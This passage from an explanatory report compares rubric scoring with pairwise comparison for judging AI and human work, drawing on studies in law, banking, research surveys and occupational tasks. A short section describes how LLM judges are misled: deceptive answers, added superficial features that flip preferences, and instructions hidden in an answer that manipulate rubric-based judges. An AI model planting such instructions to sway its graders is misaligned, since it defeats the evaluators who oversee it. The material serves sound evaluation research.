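This may be a weakness of these particular rubrics. Harvey compiled them in 2024, before these outputs existed, so nobody had chosen the criteria to tell the three levels apart. Harvey also explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. About 80% of those criteria matched one of the six qualities the researchers had varied. Most of the matches were about completeness, so a memo that handled an ambiguous clause well might have earned little credit for it.

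One LLM judge, GPT-5.4, also deducted more points from better work. It gave intermediate, good and excellent work an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so excellent work ranked last. GPT-5.4's scores put excellent work above intermediate work in 37% of tasks with the deductions and 83% without them. Removing penalties made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

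The deductions may have been correct. Excellent outputs were much longer, so they may have contained more errors or more material that the reader didn't need. The researchers' instructions defined excellence partly as completeness, and conciseness wasn't one of the six qualities. A rubric that penalizes unnecessary background could produce a different order from the intended one and still be right for the support team.

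### How much of the preference was for length

The excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, so someone could have scored well without knowing any law.

The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to return for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent output and generated a new version of the weaker one that reversed the length gap. For example, if the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. The excellent outputs had won 70.3% of the original comparisons between these pairs, but won only 43.7% of the new ones.

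To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

Before = 50% + Q + L

After = 50% + Q − L

Half the drop from 70.3% to 43.7%, or 13.3 points, is the advantage associated with length. The other 7.0 points of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance come from everything else. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. This estimate is rough because there were so few lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

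The 66% is not necessarily all bias. A longer legal memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, so the new versions may have improved as they got longer. Rewriting them to a target length could also have changed their quality in other ways. Still, if the estimate is right, excellent outputs would win about 57% of comparisons against competing outputs of the same length. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, though the two figures cover different mixes of pairs and the rubric figure comes from outputs of unequal length.

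Shortcuts such as length may also explain the speed of comparison, as the researchers acknowledge. In half the original comparisons, the two documents differed in length by about 600 words or more, and most people take over two minutes to read 600 words carefully. The lawyers didn't have to reread everything, because they saw the same three outputs in different pairs, but they probably skimmed.

Even if the result holds, it concerns only how well each method ranks outputs by quality. The researchers don't present *JudgmentBench* as a reason to give up rubrics, because a rubric gives a verdict on each criterion that others can check, while a preference doesn't show why one output won. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers by quality.

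### Other work judged both ways

Pairwise comparison may help partly because people and models tend to use only a small part of a scoring scale. *Before the Action* (2026) tests how well models propose hypotheses and evaluates the same outputs by rubric and by pairwise comparison. In the scientific fields, 95% to 98% of the rubric assessments were 4 or higher on a five-point scale, which left little room to separate good models from very good ones. The rankings from the two methods had a Kendall's tau between 0.52 and 0.82, meaning they ordered 9% to 24% of model pairs differently.

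The researchers had no independent ranking to show which of the two was right. They chose pairwise comparisons for the main ranking and kept the rubric scores for diagnosing problems.

Bunched scores can still be in the right order, however. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparison matched human scores of research papers better than direct scoring did, but only until the researchers recalibrated the scores. Comparison's advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from ranking the papers more accurately. A team that only wants to know which of two models is better may therefore gain less from comparison than a team that needs a dependable passing mark.

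In investment banking, rubrics and bankers' preferences agreed well about accuracy but not about formatting. For *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), experienced bankers wrote 100 tasks and rubrics with an average of 150 criteria each. The tasks call for the kinds of spreadsheets, slide decks and reports that junior bankers produce. In part of the study, bankers compared two models' work side by side, without knowing which model had produced it, and chose the better work for formatting, accuracy and overall quality.

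| Models compared | Average rubric scores | Formatting | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | 58 and 31 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) | 58 and 53 | 51.7% | 82.6% | 75.9% |

The last three columns show how often the bankers preferred the model with the higher rubric score, leaving out ties. Almost any reasonable method would separate GPT-5.4 from Grok 4. The comparison with Claude is more informative. There, the rubric total predicted the bankers' preferences on accuracy fairly well, but predicted their preferences on formatting no better than chance.

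Lau and colleagues intended something like this, because senior bankers had told them to give technical correctness far more weight than presentation. When two models are close, the total is therefore a poor guide to their formatting. The rubric's separate categories were more useful, since Claude led on client readiness, which includes presentation, despite its lower total. A buyer who cared most about presentation should have looked at that category instead of the total.

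The bankers' preferences weren't a perfect standard either. When the researchers questioned them afterward, many admitted that they had missed critical checks, such as whether a spreadsheet's key values were formulas or typed-in numbers. Typed-in numbers don't update when a banker changes an assumption, but they can look identical to formulas on screen, so a written criterion helps by reminding people to click on the cell and check.

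### Comparing whole work products and explaining the choice

People can compare work more carefully and explain their judgments. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts in each field compare models' work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks, with a human professional's version. The experts saw the request and its reference files but not who had produced each piece. Each comparison took over an hour on average, versus about two minutes in *JudgmentBench*.

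Even with that much time, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, since the experts often considered style and layout as well as correctness.

They also wrote detailed reasons for their choices, which the researchers grouped to find out why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. The researchers then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5, among other things, to check its layout and avoid excess words, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

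A comparison can therefore help diagnose problems if the judge explains their choice. But Patwardhan and colleagues assigned each explanation to only one category and left the category blank when the reason was unclear. If an expert rejected Output B for both its wrong date and its length, one of those faults would not be counted. Experts also choose what to mention, so an output may have faults that the explanations leave out.

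### When seeing both outputs misleads a judge

Language models can be easier to mislead when they compare two outputs than when they score each one separately. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two sets of answers that people had already judged. The first set contained 1,131 judgments of ordinary chatbot answers. The second contained 319 pairs in which one answer followed the instructions and the other looked impressive but didn't.

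They also tested a method called PREPAIR, in which the judge analyzes each answer without seeing the other, then chooses a winner based on both answers and both analyses. The table shows how often each method matched the human judgment.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs: scored separately | Compared directly | PREPAIR | Ordinary pairs: scored separately | Compared directly | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
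| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Direct comparison did better than scoring on ordinary pairs and worse on deceptive ones. PREPAIR recovered much of the loss on deceptive pairs for most of these judges, but usually did slightly worse than direct comparison on ordinary ones. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the table, scoring and comparing differed by less than 2 points on deceptive pairs. All four models are old now, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current judges.

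The judges often noticed the flaw and chose the flawed answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong choices and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. In the support example, a judge might point out Output B's wrong date and still prefer its thorough, well-organized summary.

When GPT-4o-mini was asked to analyze each answer separately but could already see both, it judged 68.7% of the deceptive pairs correctly, barely more than with direct comparison. PREPAIR needs an extra model call to analyze each output, but the judge can reuse that analysis whenever the same output appears in another pair.

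A newer experiment also found that comparison was easier to manipulate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that an LLM judge liked but that didn't improve the answers. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of judgments based on absolute scores.

These results seem to contradict *JudgmentBench*, where all eight LLM judges did better with comparison. A likely explanation is that superficial cues helped judges in *JudgmentBench* but misled them in the deceptive pairs. The longer output in *JudgmentBench* was almost always the one the researchers intended to be better, so a judge who favored length would usually be right, whereas the more impressive answer in the deceptive pairs was always wrong. The support team's problem looks more like the deceptive pairs, because the longer Output B is the worse note.

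Separate scoring also has weaknesses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of a rubric's levels affects which level a judge chooses. Changing only that order gave a different top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Instructions hidden in an answer can also manipulate the judge. According to *SoK*, such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across judges that used rubrics. The support team should vary the order of the levels when it scores notes, and the order of the notes when it compares them.

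### Comparing with a rubric in hand

A judge can also read the rubric and decide which output is better overall, without adding up points. This avoids some problems with fixed weights. Under the support team's rubric, the 48-word note with the wrong date got more points than the accurate 90-word note that was half background. A colleague who knew the criteria and saw both notes could decide that the wrong date mattered more.

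*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses this method to compare AI systems' work with experts' work on GDPval tasks. An LLM judge gets the task, the rubric, the source files and both versions, without being told who produced each version. The order of the versions is balanced across comparisons. Three different judges agreed with one another on 72.3% to 77.2% of the comparisons, which is moderate consistency. The study didn't repeat the comparisons without the rubric, so its results can't show whether the rubric helped.

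*SoK* reports more direct evidence from US law exams, where a pairwise judge given the rubric matched ordinary rubric grading. The review concludes that the objection applies to how people usually run comparisons rather than to comparison itself. It adds that nobody has tested comparisons against fixed reference answers with a reason for each criterion.

For the support team, such a comparison might record that Output A has the right date, that Output B includes background the colleague doesn't need, and that both state the customer's request. The team could then check the overall choice against these observations. But the choice might still not follow from them, as Jeong and colleagues found when judges described a flaw and then ignored it.

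### Comparing on one criterion at a time

The team could also ask which note is more faithful, which is more concise and which is clearer, instead of which is better overall. EvalLM's judge also compared outputs one criterion at a time. If staff compared notes from several models this way, the team could compute a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each criterion. Together, these rankings would be close to the table of qualities the team wanted at the start, and it could then choose how much weight to give each criterion.

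Each criterion needs enough votes of its own. By Lee's rule, confirming a difference in conciseness would take about 29 votes if Model A won 80% of them, but confirming a difference in clarity would take about 263 if Model A won only 60%. The same person can answer all the questions about a pair, which saves reading time but makes one answer more likely to influence the next.

These verdicts are still relative, so the team also needs a pass-or-fail check for anything a note must get right.

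Asking evaluators about each quality separately also doesn't guarantee that they judge each one independently. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that write surveys of academic research. In the main part of its human evaluation, 22 experts from nine fields outside computer science each compared 50 pairs of surveys, judging the outline, content and references separately. The study then measured how often an expert who preferred one survey on one quality also preferred it on another.

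| Qualities compared | Same survey preferred on both | Correlation between the two rankings of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and content | 69.4% | 0.450 |
| Outline and references | 58.3% | 0.267 |
| Content and references | 55.6% | 0.067 |

Unrelated verdicts would favor the same survey about half the time. Verdicts on references agreed with the others at close to that rate, so the experts weren't just repeating one overall preference. Verdicts on outline and content agreed more often. Guo and colleagues think section titles and headings influenced how the experts judged the content, a form of the halo effect that also appears in ordinary ratings. But a system that plans a survey well may also write better content, and the agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

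Rubrics did better in the same study than in *JudgmentBench*, at least for outlines. An LLM judge scored the surveys with rubrics made for each academic field, and its ranking of outlines correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from the experts' comparisons. In a separate test with seven computer scientists, the correlation was 0.77 for outlines but only 0.10 for content. When the judge gave holistic scores instead, the correlations were −0.13 and −0.17.

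Headings may have affected the experts' verdicts, so the poor result for content doesn't prove that the content rubric was wrong. But two LLM judges using the rubric agreed much less about content (0.34) than about outlines (0.88), so the criteria may also have been hard to apply.

Guo and colleagues also used comparisons to set the rubric's weights. They had Gemini 3 Pro choose between surveys, then used a Bradley-Terry model to find the weights that best predicted its choices. For outlines, the rubric with equal weights ordered 80.2% of pairs as the computer scientists did, and the new weights raised this only slightly, to 81.0%. If the support team tried this, its own staff would need to make the comparisons, because an outside judge's choices would build that judge's taste for detail into the weights.

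The team can test whether its staff judge the qualities separately by making pairs that differ in only one of them. It could take a good note, add two accurate sentences of background, and ask staff which version is more concise and which is more faithful. Staff should choose the original as more concise and see no difference in faithfulness, so this test needs a "no difference" option. If they also call the longer version less faithful, its length has affected their judgment of its faithfulness.
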